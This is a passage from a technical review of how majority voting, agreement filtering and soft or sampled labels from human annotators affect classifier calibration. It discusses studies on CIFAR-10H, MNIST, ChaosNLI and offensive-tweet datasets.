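Aitchison illustrates this with two overlapping clouds of points, one for cats and one for dogs. Removing the points on which seven simulated annotators disagreed left two clusters with a sparse region between them. Any classifier that puts its boundary in that region will do well on the remaining points, but those points contain little information about how gradually its confidence should change between the clusters.

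### What the five-annotator calculation assumes

The 98.6% figure is correct only if annotators vote independently on any given input. The distortion is smaller if they all sometimes accept the same suggested answer. For example, the annotation software might display a suggestion that all the annotators simply accept on one photograph in five. If the suggestion is "yes" 70% of the time and the model can't predict it from the photograph, the model learns a probability of about 82% for "yes" after unanimity filtering. If annotators always accepted the suggestion, every photograph would be unanimous and the filter would have no effect.

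The calculation also assumes that annotators share a standard, or at least that the builder draws new annotators at random for each example. Suppose 70% of people always call mild swearing toxic and 30% never do. With random annotators, the numbers above still hold. But if the builder hires the same five people for the whole project, and four of them belong to the first group, every comment with mild swearing gets a 4–1 vote. A model trained on majority labels learns to give these comments a 100% chance of being labeled toxic, and a unanimity filter removes them all. A model trained on labels sampled from this team learns 80% instead of the correct 70%, because five people are a poor sample of the population.

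The calculation describes the lowest point of the average penalty when there is plenty of data. Training may not reach that point, and measuring the size of the effect in real classifiers requires experiments on filtered training sets.

### Why majority labels inflate the weights

The effect of majority voting on the log-odds varies by example. Taking the majority of five votes multiplies a label's log-odds by 1.9 if each vote has a 70% chance of choosing that label, and by 2.3 if the chance is 95%. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) worked out the effect on a model that has to fit a whole dataset.

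In their basic model, an input is a list of numbers x. A list of weights θ turns it into a score s, by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Every annotator independently says "yes" with probability

P(yes | x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The score is therefore the log-odds of a "yes". The direction of θ, meaning the relative sizes of the weights, determines which inputs get a positive score and so which label the model predicts. The overall size of the weights determines the model's confidence. Doubling every weight leaves the predicted labels unchanged but raises 70% confidence to 84%.

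Cheng and colleagues compare two ways to estimate θ by minimising cross-entropy. One treats all m votes on each input as separate labels, which is equivalent to training on the vote shares. The other uses only the majority label. As the number of inputs grows, the all-votes estimate converges to the true weights. The majority-label estimate converges to the right direction, but its weights are too large by a factor that grows in proportion to √m.

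The square root is easiest to explain near the boundary, where the score s is small and each annotator says "yes" with probability about 1/2 + s/4.

1. Among m votes, "yes" leads by ms/2 on average.
2. Chance moves this lead up or down by about √m votes.
3. The probability of a "yes" majority depends on the average lead divided by the size of these chance movements, which is √m × s/2.

A score of 0.2 means that about 55% of annotators say "yes". With 25 annotators, the average lead for "yes" is half the size of the typical chance variation in that lead, and "yes" wins about 69% of the time. With 100 annotators, the average lead equals the typical chance variation, and "yes" wins about 84% of the time. A logistic model has to multiply its scores by something proportional to √m, where m is the number of annotators, to reproduce these outcomes. Cheng and colleagues prove this for normally distributed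 inputs by finding the weight size at which the slope of the average penalty is zero, and then extend the proof to other distributions.

Paying for more votes and then keeping only the majority label therefore makes the overconfidence worse. In the 70% example, five annotators produce a "yes" majority 84% of the time, and 21 produce one 97% of the time.

More inputs don't solve this problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that weights of a different size can produce exactly the same majority labels when combined with a different number of annotators and a different curve from scores to probabilities. Someone who doesn't know how many people voted or how their votes depend on the score therefore can't work out from the labels how divided the annotators were.

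Majority labels also make the direction of the weights harder to estimate. For normally distributed inputs, the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m with all votes, but only 1/√m with majority labels. When most annotators lean clearly one way, the result of the vote is almost certain and gives little information about the weights. Only inputs close to an even split are informative, and they make up a share of about 1/√m. Majority voting therefore loses less precision when more of the inputs are near an even split.

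### When voting is the better choice

These results assume that the logistic curve correctly describes how annotators respond. Annotators may be more erratic than it implies, or some may be much more reliable than others. Cheng and colleagues show that voting has a real advantage in those cases.

| | All votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weights, correct curve | Correct | Too large, grows with √m |
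| Variance of direction, correct curve | Falls as 1/m | Falls as 1/√m |
| Size of weights, wrong curve | Can be wrong, but doesn't grow with m | Too large, grows with √m |
| Variance of direction, wrong curve | Stops falling as m grows | Falls as 1/√m |

If the curve is wrong, the all-votes model predicts the wrong vote shares even at its best fit. Collecting more votes per input measures those shares more precisely but doesn't correct the predictions, so the estimated direction still depends on which inputs are in the dataset. Beyond some point, more votes per input stop helping, though more inputs still do.

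Majority labels are less sensitive to the shape of the curve. With many votes, almost all their information comes from inputs near the boundary, where any smooth curve is close to a straight line through 50%. The method mainly needs annotators to favor the correct label on average. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, when annotators do follow the logistic curve, no method that uses only majority labels can make the variance of the direction fall faster as m grows. They conclude that cleaning labels by vote can make sense when nobody can model the annotators well.

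This is a strong argument for voting if a developer needs only the predicted label. The probabilities will still be overconfident, because the weights from majority labels grow with √m whether or not the curve is right. Cheng and colleagues also describe a way to get both benefits by first estimating the curve or each annotator's reliability, then fitting the model to all the votes. If those estimates approach the truth as the data grows, the variance falls as 1/m again.

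Wei and colleagues also find that neither approach is always better. They assume that every example has one true label and that annotators make random errors, and they measure success against the true labels. Their analysis favours keeping the labels separate when annotators make many errors or when there are few annotators, but combining them by vote may work better when many fairly accurate people label each example. This is a rule of thumb rather than a precise threshold, because they compare upper limits on the error, not the error itself. They also treat every dissenting vote as a mistake, so their theory doesn't address whether a model's confidence matches the division of opinion.

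### Tests on birds, CIFAR-10H and simulated annotators

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on two real datasets. BlueBirds has 108 images of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels per image from paid online workers. They used an existing image network to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, compressed these to 25, and fitted the two logistic models using labels from 1 to 35 annotators. They repeated the procedure 100 times, each time measuring errors on images left out of the fitting.

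Classification error was how often the model's prediction differed from individual annotators' sampled labels, not from the majority label. Calibration error was the distance between the model's log-odds and the log-odds of the observed vote share. Both models classified better as the number of annotators grew. The model that used all the votes had significantly lower classification and calibration error than the majority model.

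The second dataset was CIFAR-10H, with about 50 votes per photograph. Cheng and colleagues split the ten-way task into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a cat. They saw little difference between the two methods on the full dataset. The theory predicts this, because they found that annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and both methods use the same label for those images. They then restricted the test to 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. As they added votes from up to 45 annotators, both methods again improved, but the majority method improved less.

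These experiments support the theory in the setting it describes, a simple model on top of fixed image features. But they are small, and the CIFAR-10H result appeared only after Cheng and colleagues picked out the disputed images. A developer whose dataset contains few such images may see almost no average benefit from keeping the votes, even if the benefit on those images is large.

For a larger test, they simulated annotators for CIFAR-10's 60,000 photographs. They treated a trained network's output probabilities as the true probabilities, drew labels from them, and varied how erratic the annotators were. The most likely label typically had a probability of only 10.5% in one setting, barely better than guessing among ten categories, and 42% in another. The model trained on all the votes made fewer classification errors than models trained on majority labels or on the output of the aggregators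 Dawid–Skene and GLAD. Training on the aggregators' probabilities worked better than training on only their top labels.

This experiment favored the all-votes method because the simulated annotators followed exactly the kind of model that the method fitted. It also measured only classification error, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

### Other causes of overconfidence

Large networks can become overconfident without label voting or filtering. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using the dataset's single published label for each image. LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%.

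Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network during training), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They didn't claim to prove that these changes caused the problem, but they observed a plausible mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy, the loss it is trained to minimise, by becoming more confident. Late in one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images got worse.

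*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes both underconfident and overconfident networks and finds consistent differences between families of models, so size alone doesn't determine calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) draws the more general lesson from Guo and colleagues that a penalty can be lowest at the correct probabilities without guaranteeing good probabilities after training.

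The type of label still matters for a network large enough to memorise its training examples. With a hard label, the penalty keeps falling as the network's confidence in that label approaches 100%, whereas with a soft label of 80% cat and 20% dog, the penalty starts to rise once confidence in "cat" exceeds 80%. Sampled labels lose their advantage here because a network that memorises one sampled label per photograph can become almost certain of whichever vote the builder drew. Soft labels prevent this on disputed examples.

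## What did CIFAR-10H show about learning from human disagreement?

Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H for what became the best-known test of soft labels on full-size image networks. Networks trained on human votes on each image's label were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Later experiments support this result, but they also show that new votes can help by correcting bad labels, not only by recording disagreement.

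### How Peterson and colleagues collected the votes

The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cat, dog, frog, ship and truck. According to *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), its creators searched the internet for each category's name or a narrower term, then shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. There is usually a right answer because each picture shows a real object, such as a frog. People disagree mainly because shrinking the picture removed the details that would have identified the object. CIFAR-10H is therefore good evidence about ambiguous inputs, but little evidence about disagreements over standards or values.

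Peterson and colleagues wanted this ambiguity because people rarely make mistakes on sharp photographs of clearly different things, and finding a pattern in such rare mistakes would take a huge number of votes. They recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each to categorize 200 images from the CIFAR-10 test set as quickly and accurately as possible. An obvious image came up after every 20 trials, and the researchers excluded 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 judgments of 10,000 images, with an average of 51 and at least 47 per image.

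Most CIFAR-10H images are easy for people to label. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) reports that the most popular label gets 95.4% of the votes on average, and Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the images account for most of the uncertainty. Any average over the whole dataset therefore mostly reflects images whose soft and hard labels are nearly the same.

### Less confidence in wrong answers

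In the first experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of convolutional network, then the standard design for image classification. They trained each type once on the vote distributions and once on CIFAR-10's published hard labels. The published labels were not majority labels from the new votes, which later became the main objection to the experiment.

The researchers used 10-fold cross-validation. They split the 10,000 images into ten parts and trained each network ten times, leaving out a different part each time, so each run had 9,000 training images. Since the usual test images were now training data, they tested the networks on the 50,000 images normally used for training.

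They also used test sets that were increasingly unlike the training images, because they expected information about uncertainty to help most on unfamiliar pictures. One contained photographs of the same categories taken from ImageNet, another large image collection. The least similar set, ImageNet-Far, defined the categories more loosely, so that an ibex or a gazelle counted as a "deer" and a zebra as a "horse".

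| Average over the eight networks | Published hard labels | Human soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy, ImageNet-Far | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The scores in all four rows compare the networks' predictions with the published labels of the test images, not with people's votes. Soft labels gave higher accuracy and lower cross-entropy for every network on every test set.

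Undoing the logarithm in the cross-entropy figures gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the networks assigned to the correct label. This mean rose from about 50% to 61% on CIFAR-10 and from about 6% to 17% on ImageNet-Far.

A network that gave each of the ten labels a probability of 10% on every picture would have a cross-entropy of 2.3. The networks trained on hard labels did worse than this on ImageNet-Far, with a cross-entropy of 2.9, even though they got almost half of the pictures right. This can happen only if they gave almost no probability to the correct label on many of the pictures they got wrong. The networks trained on soft labels had a cross-entropy of 1.8, which is better than an even spread. They also got two more pictures right in every hundred, but that can explain only a small part of the improvement.

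Peterson and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence on images left out of training. The soft-label networks were far less confident than the hard-label networks when they were wrong, but only marginally less confident when they were right, so soft labels did not simply lower confidence everywhere. The soft-label networks also scored about 5% better at ranking the second most likely label, which means they learned something about which categories people confuse.

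### Sampled labels work as well as soft labels

The first experiment doesn't show which property of the vote distributions helps. A second experiment compared several targets in a fairer setting. Peterson and colleagues first trained each network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 9,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and measured its cross-entropy on the remaining 1,000. The results for VGG, one of the older designs, are typical.

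| Target during fine-tuning | Cross-entropy against the votes | Cross-entropy against published labels |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Published hard label | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| *Mixup* of published labels | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| One soft label per category | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Each image's own soft label | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Sampled label, redrawn on every pass | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The second row is the right baseline because adding 9,000 images helps regardless of how they are labeled. Compared with it, training on the images' own soft labels lowered the cross-entropy against the votes from 0.54 to 0.34. The entropy of the votes is the same in both cases, so the KL divergence also fell by 0.20.

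The middle rows test simpler ways of softening the labels. *Mixup* blends pairs of photographs and their labels in the same proportion, without using any votes. The "one soft label per category" version averages the votes within each category, so every cat gets the same target. For VGG, it achieved about 60% of the improvement. So a good part of the improvement came from learning that cats in general look like dogs, and the rest came from learning which particular cats do.

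The sampled labels in the last row are also hard labels, but they did almost as well as the full soft labels (0.35 against 0.34). Hard labels alone therefore can't explain why a network becomes overconfident. Majority labels cause overconfidence because they give an image people disagree on the same label every time.

With sampled labels, Peterson and colleagues drew a new vote for each image on every pass through the data. If 80% of people call a photograph a cat and 20% call it a dog, then over 150 passes the network sees "cat" about 120 times and "dog" about 30 times. Its average penalty over these draws is close to

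−0.8 log q(cat) − 0.2 log q(dog)

which is exactly the cross-entropy against the soft label. The network can't memorise a single answer because the answer keeps changing. A dataset builder still has to keep all the votes to do this, so sampling is an alternative to training on soft labels, not to collecting them.

The right-hand column of the table shows that cross-entropy against the published labels was 0.20 with hard labels and 0.21 with soft or sampled labels. Training on the votes therefore doesn't help someone who wants only the correct category for photographs much like the training images. On a separate set of about 2,000 photographs from outside CIFAR-10, however, VGG's cross-entropy against the published labels fell from 0.62 to 0.49 with soft labels. The votes seem to matter more on other collections of images, which fits the first experiment.

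Peterson and colleagues also made small changes to the pixels of the test images to fool the network. On these images, VGG's accuracy was 7% after fine-tuning on hard labels and 8% after fine-tuning on soft labels, but its cross-entropy was 7.9 with hard labels and 4.1 with soft labels. The soft-label network assigned less probability to its wrong answers, though its cross-entropy was still far worse than that of a network that gave every label a probability of 10%.

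### What about calibration error?

Peterson and colleagues reported cross-entropy and confidence but not ECE. Cross-entropy depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so their results don't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Tao and colleagues later measured ECE on half of the CIFAR-10H images, using labels sampled from the votes. Before they applied their own confidence adjustment, two image networks had ECEs of 4.3% and 4.5%. A network that put 100% on the majority label of every image would have an ECE of about 4.6%, because that label gets 95.4% of the votes on average. The measured figures are about what one would expect from networks that are nearly certain of the majority label on every image.

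Since most of the images are easy, this small average can hide severe overconfidence on the few images that divide people.

### Did the new votes just correct wrong labels?

The networks trained on soft labels had two advantages over those trained on published labels, because soft labels record disagreement and can also correct wrong labels. If the published label of an image is "cat" but 45 of 51 people see a dog, the soft label moves most of the probability to "dog" and also records that six people disagreed. If many published labels are wrong, a network could improve because of these corrections even if the information about disagreement were useless.

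In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) raise this objection to Peterson and colleagues' results and test it with a control. They collected new votes and used them to make two targets, a soft label and a new majority label. Both targets favour the same category, so any difference between networks trained on them must come from the disagreement. Comparing networks trained on the original labels with those trained on the new majority labels measures the effect of the corrections.

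Pavlovic and colleagues used images from MNIST, a classic dataset of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, a dataset of digit pairs blended by a neural network and labeled with the output probabilities of an existing digit classifier. They deliberately picked many difficult images, about 5,500 in total. About six annotators labeled each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. An "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes".

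The annotators were unanimous on 60% of the MNIST images but only 19% of the blended ones. Their majority label differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the blended images.

A "correction" in this experiment changes a label to what most people see, which isn't always the truth. If someone meant to write a 7 but it looks like a 1, the correction replaces a label that matches the writer's intention with one that matches how readers see the digit. The majority label is the one that matters for calibration to the votes.

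The table gives the KL divergence between LeNet's predictions and the human soft labels on test images, where lower is better. LeNet was the most capable of the three small networks in the study.

| Training target | MNIST, unanimous | MNIST, disputed | Blended, unanimous | Blended, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 0.18 | 2.21 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
| New majority label | 0.18 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
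| Human soft label | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

On disputed MNIST digits, switching from the original labels to the new majority labels lowered the KL divergence by 0.55, and switching from majority to soft labels lowered it by another 0.99. On disputed blended digits, the first switch lowered it more (0.71) than the second (0.43). So the objection is partly right, because comparing soft labels with old published labels can greatly overstate the value of the disagreement, especially when the old labels are poor. But the disagreement still made a large additional difference in both datasets.

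On unanimous images, soft labels made almost no difference compared with the new majority labels. The two kinds of label are practically identical for these images, so soft labels could have had an effect only through what the network learned from other images. The result therefore shows that learning uncertainty from disputed images had little effect on the network's predictions for clear ones.

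Training on soft labels instead of majority labels also lowered the Brier score against the votes on disputed MNIST digits, from 0.28 to 0.19. Late in training, LeNet's average confidence on disputed digits was 96% with majority labels and 79% with soft labels. On unanimous digits, it was 99% and 96%.

The gains in accuracy were much smaller. Soft labels improved LeNet's accuracy, measured against the new majority labels, by 2.9 percentage points on disputed MNIST digits and 1.6 on unanimous ones. The corrections alone did not improve accuracy on MNIST, but they added almost 15 points on unanimous blended digits, because many of the original labels there did not match what people saw.

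Soft labels solved only part of the problem. The KL divergence was still 0.67, well above the 0.43 of a model that gives "cat" a 99% probability on the blurry photograph.

### Could corrections explain the CIFAR-10H results?

CIFAR-10's published labels seem much closer in quality to the MNIST labels than to the blended-digit labels. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) puts the average CIFAR-10H annotator's accuracy against the published labels at 95%, almost the same as the most popular label's average share of the votes, 95.4%. If the most popular label often differed from the published one, annotator accuracy would be clearly lower than that share, unless the votes on those images were nearly tied. The votes could therefore probably correct few of the published labels.

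The CIFAR-10H test by Cheng and colleagues also avoids this problem, because both of its targets came from the same votes, and keeping all the votes still helped on the disputed images. But they used a simple model, so their result doesn't show how much of Peterson and colleagues' improvement would remain if someone retrained all eight networks on majority labels from the new votes. Most of it probably would, at least on the disputed images.

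### Soft labels from a model

Replacing annotators with another model's probabilities worked badly on Ambiguous-MNIST, whose original labels are soft labels from a classifier. On disputed blended digits, LeNet's KL divergence from the human votes was 1.61 after training on those labels and 0.91 after training on hard majority labels from people. In this test, the source of the labels mattered more than whether they were soft.

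LeNet learned the classifier's labels easily. After training on these labels, its top prediction on disputed digits matched the classifier's top label 88% of the time but the human majority only 56% of the time. Its confidence was also almost unrelated to the annotators' average doubt, with a correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.44 after training on human majority labels and −0.67 after training on human soft labels. A strong negative correlation means that the network is less confident when people are less sure. These correlations describe behaviour during training, so they are weaker evidence than the KL divergences on test images.

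Peterson and colleagues had found a milder version of the same problem. They averaged the probabilities of all eight CIFAR-10 networks before fine-tuning and compared the average with the human votes. Its cross-entropy was 0.41, lower than any single network's but higher than VGG's after fine-tuning on human soft labels. Networks trained on hard labels learn some of the similarities that people see, but not enough to replace the votes.

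The result for blended digits may be specific to how that dataset's creators made the images and labels. Pavlovic and colleagues accept that better methods might come closer to human judgments. Their other findings also come from small networks and simple pictures, which they chose deliberately because a large network could memorise a few thousand digits and hide the differences between the targets. The MNIST test set had only 457 images, and about 40% of them were disputed if the set resembled the full sample.

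They warn against assuming that soft labels will have similar effects on complex photographs, medical images or language. In a small follow-up, they trained four networks, including a residual network and a vision transformer, on a photograph dataset called CIFAR-10S. With soft labels, the networks' confidence varied less between training runs and followed human uncertainty more closely. This agrees with the digit results, but the follow-up didn't measure calibration on new images.

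### Can six annotators replace fifty?

Collins and colleagues created CIFAR-10S to get soft labels without paying for 51 votes per image. They also pointed out that votes can hide annotators' uncertainty. If every annotator thinks a picture is 51% likely to show a cat and 49% likely to show a dog, they will all click "cat", and the vote distribution will be 100% cat.

The researchers therefore asked annotators for probabilities. Each person named the most likely category and gave it a probability from 0 to 100%, could add a second category with its own probability, and ticked any categories the picture definitely didn't show. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories the person had not ruled out. They averaged the answers of about six people per image. The 248 annotators labelled 1,000 images, most of which had divided the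 CIFAR-10H annotators.

For the main comparison, they trained three types of network on about 7,000 images but changed the labels of only 900. The rest kept their published hard labels. They tested the networks on 3,000 other CIFAR-10H images.

Their calibration error is similar to ECE, but it takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. They measured accuracy against the majority labels of the test images.

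| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy against the votes | Calibration error against majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Published hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Uniform labels | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 votes | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| CIFAR-10S, about 6 annotators | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Six annotators who gave probabilities were about as useful as 51 who each chose one label. Both kinds of human label lowered the calibration error from 0.277 to about 0.20, a measurement that Peterson and colleagues' study lacked.

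But uniform labels, which spread the probability evenly over the categories and contain no information about the image, lowered the calibration error just as much. The improvement in calibration error therefore doesn't depend on human judgment. If a network is too confident everywhere, almost anything that lowers its confidence brings it closer to its actual accuracy, and label smoothing had a similar effect in the same study. Training on the CIFAR-10H labels did give a lower cross-entropy against the human votes, 1.33 compared with 1.60 for uniform labels. That measure depends on which images the network is less confident about and which other categories it assigns probability to.

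Collins and colleagues also tested training with only one CIFAR-10H vote per image, so that the network got the same sampled label on every pass. On 100 of their own images, the calibration error was 0.45, no better than the 0.43 with published hard labels. When they drew a new vote each time from all 51, the error was 0.31. The test set is tiny, but the difference is large, and it supports the explanation that sampled labels work because they keep changing. Probabilities from a single annotator worked better than a single vote, with an error of 0.38.

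The detailed questions needed fewer annotators but more total time. They took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote, so six annotators needed about 192 seconds per image and 51 voters about 92, not counting the voters' initial training. If every answer on the form takes equally long, a shorter form that asked only for the most likely category and its probability would have taken an estimated 77 seconds in total, with nearly the same results. The method makes most sense when annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists, and least sense when many volunteers can label images quickly.

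It also depends on how well people can express their uncertainty as a number. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numbers because people tend to judge their own confidence poorly, and Collins and colleagues accept that "50%" may mean different things to different annotators. But both studies got useful soft labels from about six people per image, so better calibration doesn't require fifty votes per image.

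Other datasets suggest that the quality of the votes matters as well as their number. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) found in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* that soft labels from crowd votes also worked well on several AI tasks that Peterson and colleagues had not studied. In a broader comparison, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) found that the best training method varied a lot between datasets. Soft labels outperformed aggregated labels, and even trusted reference labels, when a dataset was large and had many judgments per item from good annotators. Otherwise, combining reference labels with soft labels generally gave the best accuracy against a single correct answer.

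## What happens when disputed examples are removed from training?

A classifier trained only on high-agreement examples is probably even more overconfident than one trained on majority labels, but researchers have tested this less directly than the effect of majority voting. Most experiments that filter by agreement report only accuracy, and those that report calibration changed something else at the same time.

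Voting leaves an indirect trace of disagreement in a dataset, because similar borderline comments can end up with different majority labels, and a model that sees both can't fit either with certainty. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, found a pattern like this in three datasets of social media posts. They trained models on one combined label per post, without the individual votes, and recorded the average probability each model gave that label during training. This probability was higher for posts on which annotators agreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45. It doesn't measure calibration, because it is also low when a model confidently prefers the other label. A unanimity filter removes the disputed posts, and so removes this trace of disagreement.

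### Li and Michael's experiment

The most relevant test against human votes is *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022). Adversarial data consists of examples that people write to fool a model. For the natural language inference dataset ANLI, annotators looked for sentence pairs that a model got wrong, and the dataset's builders kept a pair only if several other people agreed on the correct label. Li and Michael suspected that this check removed ambiguous pairs, and that a model trained on the rest would therefore be overconfident on ambiguous ones.

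They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on three different training sets:

- ordinary data, made up of about 943,000 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI
- adversarial data, made up of about 163,000 pairs from ANLI
- both together

Only about a tenth of SNLI's pairs have five labels, so most of SNLI never went through an agreement filter. Li and Michael tested the three models on the 3,113 pairs in ChaosNLI that have 100 votes each and sorted the results by how much the voters disagreed.

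All three models had similar accuracy, whether Li and Michael measured it against majority labels or sampled labels. The models did well on the clearest pairs and were close to guessing on the most disputed ones, which left little room for one model to do worse than another.

Their confidence differed much more. The model trained only on adversarial data was almost certain of its answer on many more pairs than the other two. All three became less certain as the voters became more divided, but this model's uncertainty grew the least. Its KL divergence from the vote distribution was much higher overall and rose faster as the voters became more divided. Among predictions with more than 80% confidence, it was significantly worse calibrated against sampled labels on the SNLI pairs. On the MultiNLI pairs, the calibration difference was borderline and appeared only at the very highest confidence.

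The model trained on both kinds of data behaved much like the one trained on ordinary data. Both were still overconfident, since their uncertainty also rose more slowly than the voters' did. Agreement filtering can therefore explain at most the adversarial model's additional overconfidence.

### Was the agreement filter responsible?

The adversarial and ordinary datasets differ in several ways besides the filter, and Li and Michael name three that could explain the result.

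One possible explanation is a change of domain. ChaosNLI's pairs come from SNLI and MultiNLI, so the text was familiar to the models trained on ordinary data but not to the model trained on adversarial data. Li and Michael reply that unfamiliar text should also have lowered the adversarial model's accuracy, and it didn't. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because confidence and accuracy can change separately, as Guo and colleagues observed late in one training run.

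The training sets also differed in size. Ordinary examples made up about 85% of the combined set, so it is unsurprising that the combined model resembled the ordinary one. The experiment shows that a very large amount of ordinary data removes the effect, but not whether a small amount would.

Finally, the pairs may already have been less ambiguous before filtering. Someone who wants to prove a model wrong has a reason to write a pair with an obvious answer. Li and Michael cite an expert's judgement that about 5% of ANLI's examples could reasonably have more than one correct label. This suggests little ambiguity, but the estimate is for the filtered dataset, so it can't show whether the writers or the filter kept ambiguity low.

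Li and Michael suggest looking at the original, unfiltered ANLI data. Training one model on all of its pairs and another on an equally large set of agreed pairs would keep the writers and the type of text the same. Until someone runs this comparison, their result is modest evidence against agreement filters. It matches what the log-odds calculation for a unanimity filter predicts, but the other explanations predict roughly the same result.

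### A closer comparison within one dataset

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of removing difficult examples in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, although they were studying a different problem. Zeroth-order optimization trains a model with less memory. The developer moves all the weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite one, and compares the penalties, instead of calculating exactly how each weight affects the penalty. *Clipping* limits how much any single example can influence a training step.

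When Gollapudi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI this way, clipping raised accuracy from about 81% to 83% but raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 2% to between 11% and 14%. They suspected that clipping weakened the influence of difficult examples, which normally penalize confident errors.

To test this, the researchers deliberately mislabeled about 10% of 1,536 training pairs, then counted how often clipping limited each of the other pairs during training. The most frequently clipped pairs, about 15% of the total, became the difficult group, and the remaining 75% became the easy group. The researchers then trained new models, without clipping, on different combinations of these groups.

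| Training pairs | Accuracy | ECE | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, difficult and deliberately mislabelled | 77.6% | 7.0% | Underconfident |
| Easy and difficult | 80.4% | 3.2% | Close to calibrated |
| Easy only | 81.5% | 5.7% | Overconfident |

Removing the wrong labels improved both accuracy and calibration. Removing the difficult pairs as well raised accuracy by another 1.1 points but made calibration worse. The share of predictions with more than 93% confidence rose from about 23% to over 53%. The accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) figures use SNLI's published test labels, which are majority labels. The overconfidence would probably be larger if measured against sampled labels.

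This is the clearest evidence that cleaning can make a model both more accurate and more overconfident. It also helps explain why a developer might get mixed results from a filter that removes both errors and difficult examples. Both removals made the model more confident relative to its accuracy, but removing errors corrected its underconfidence, while removing difficult examples made it overconfident.

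The experiment still doesn't test an agreement filter, because Gollapudi and colleagues chose the difficult pairs by how the model responded to them, not by how people voted. Some of those pairs were mislabeled in the original dataset. One has a premise about an excavator digging a hole and the hypothesis "a child was there", with the label "entailment". The easy group was also about a sixth smaller than the easy and difficult groups combined, and nobody trained a model on a random sample of the same size to check whether the smaller size mattered.

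### The case for filtering

Filtering has advantages for a developer who cares mainly about predicted labels. A careless vote can make the majority label wrong, especially when the count is close, and a model trained on wrong labels makes more mistakes.

Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, removed the training items with the lowest agreement and compared the result with training on all the items, using majority labels or average ratings. Filtering improved results on four of the five language tasks they tried, despite the smaller training sets. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.51 to 0.54 on a task similar to natural language inference, and from 0.79 to 0.81 on labeling words in tweets as nouns, verbs and so on. On a third task, detecting biased political language, filtering helped only on the disputed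 test items. Soft labels brought no consistent improvement, and they concluded that removing low-agreement items is the best strategy.

Their result is good evidence about accuracy with the classifiers they used, which mostly predate modern neural networks. But they scored every method against a single reference answer per item, so a model got no credit for matching how the annotators' votes were split. A stricter filter did worse than no filter on most tasks, which they attribute to the loss of training data.

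*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) controlled for the amount of data. Five people judged whether each of about 10,700 tweets was offensive. The researchers made three training sets of 900 tweets each, one for each level of agreement, with the same mix of topics and of offensive and inoffensive tweets. They fine-tuned BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, on each set and on combinations of them.

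| Training tweets | Number of tweets | F1 against majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| Split 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| Split 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 |

The tweets with 3–2 votes were clearly the least useful, and adding them to the other two sets slightly lowered the score. But they did contain information, because F1 fell from 0.639 to 0.505 when Leonardelli and colleagues replaced their labels with random ones. The model trained on unanimous and 4–1 tweets was slightly better at predicting the majority label of other 3–2 tweets than the model trained on 3–2 tweets, scoring 0.574 compared with 0.567. Both scores are poor, which makes sense if another five people could easily have produced the opposite majority.

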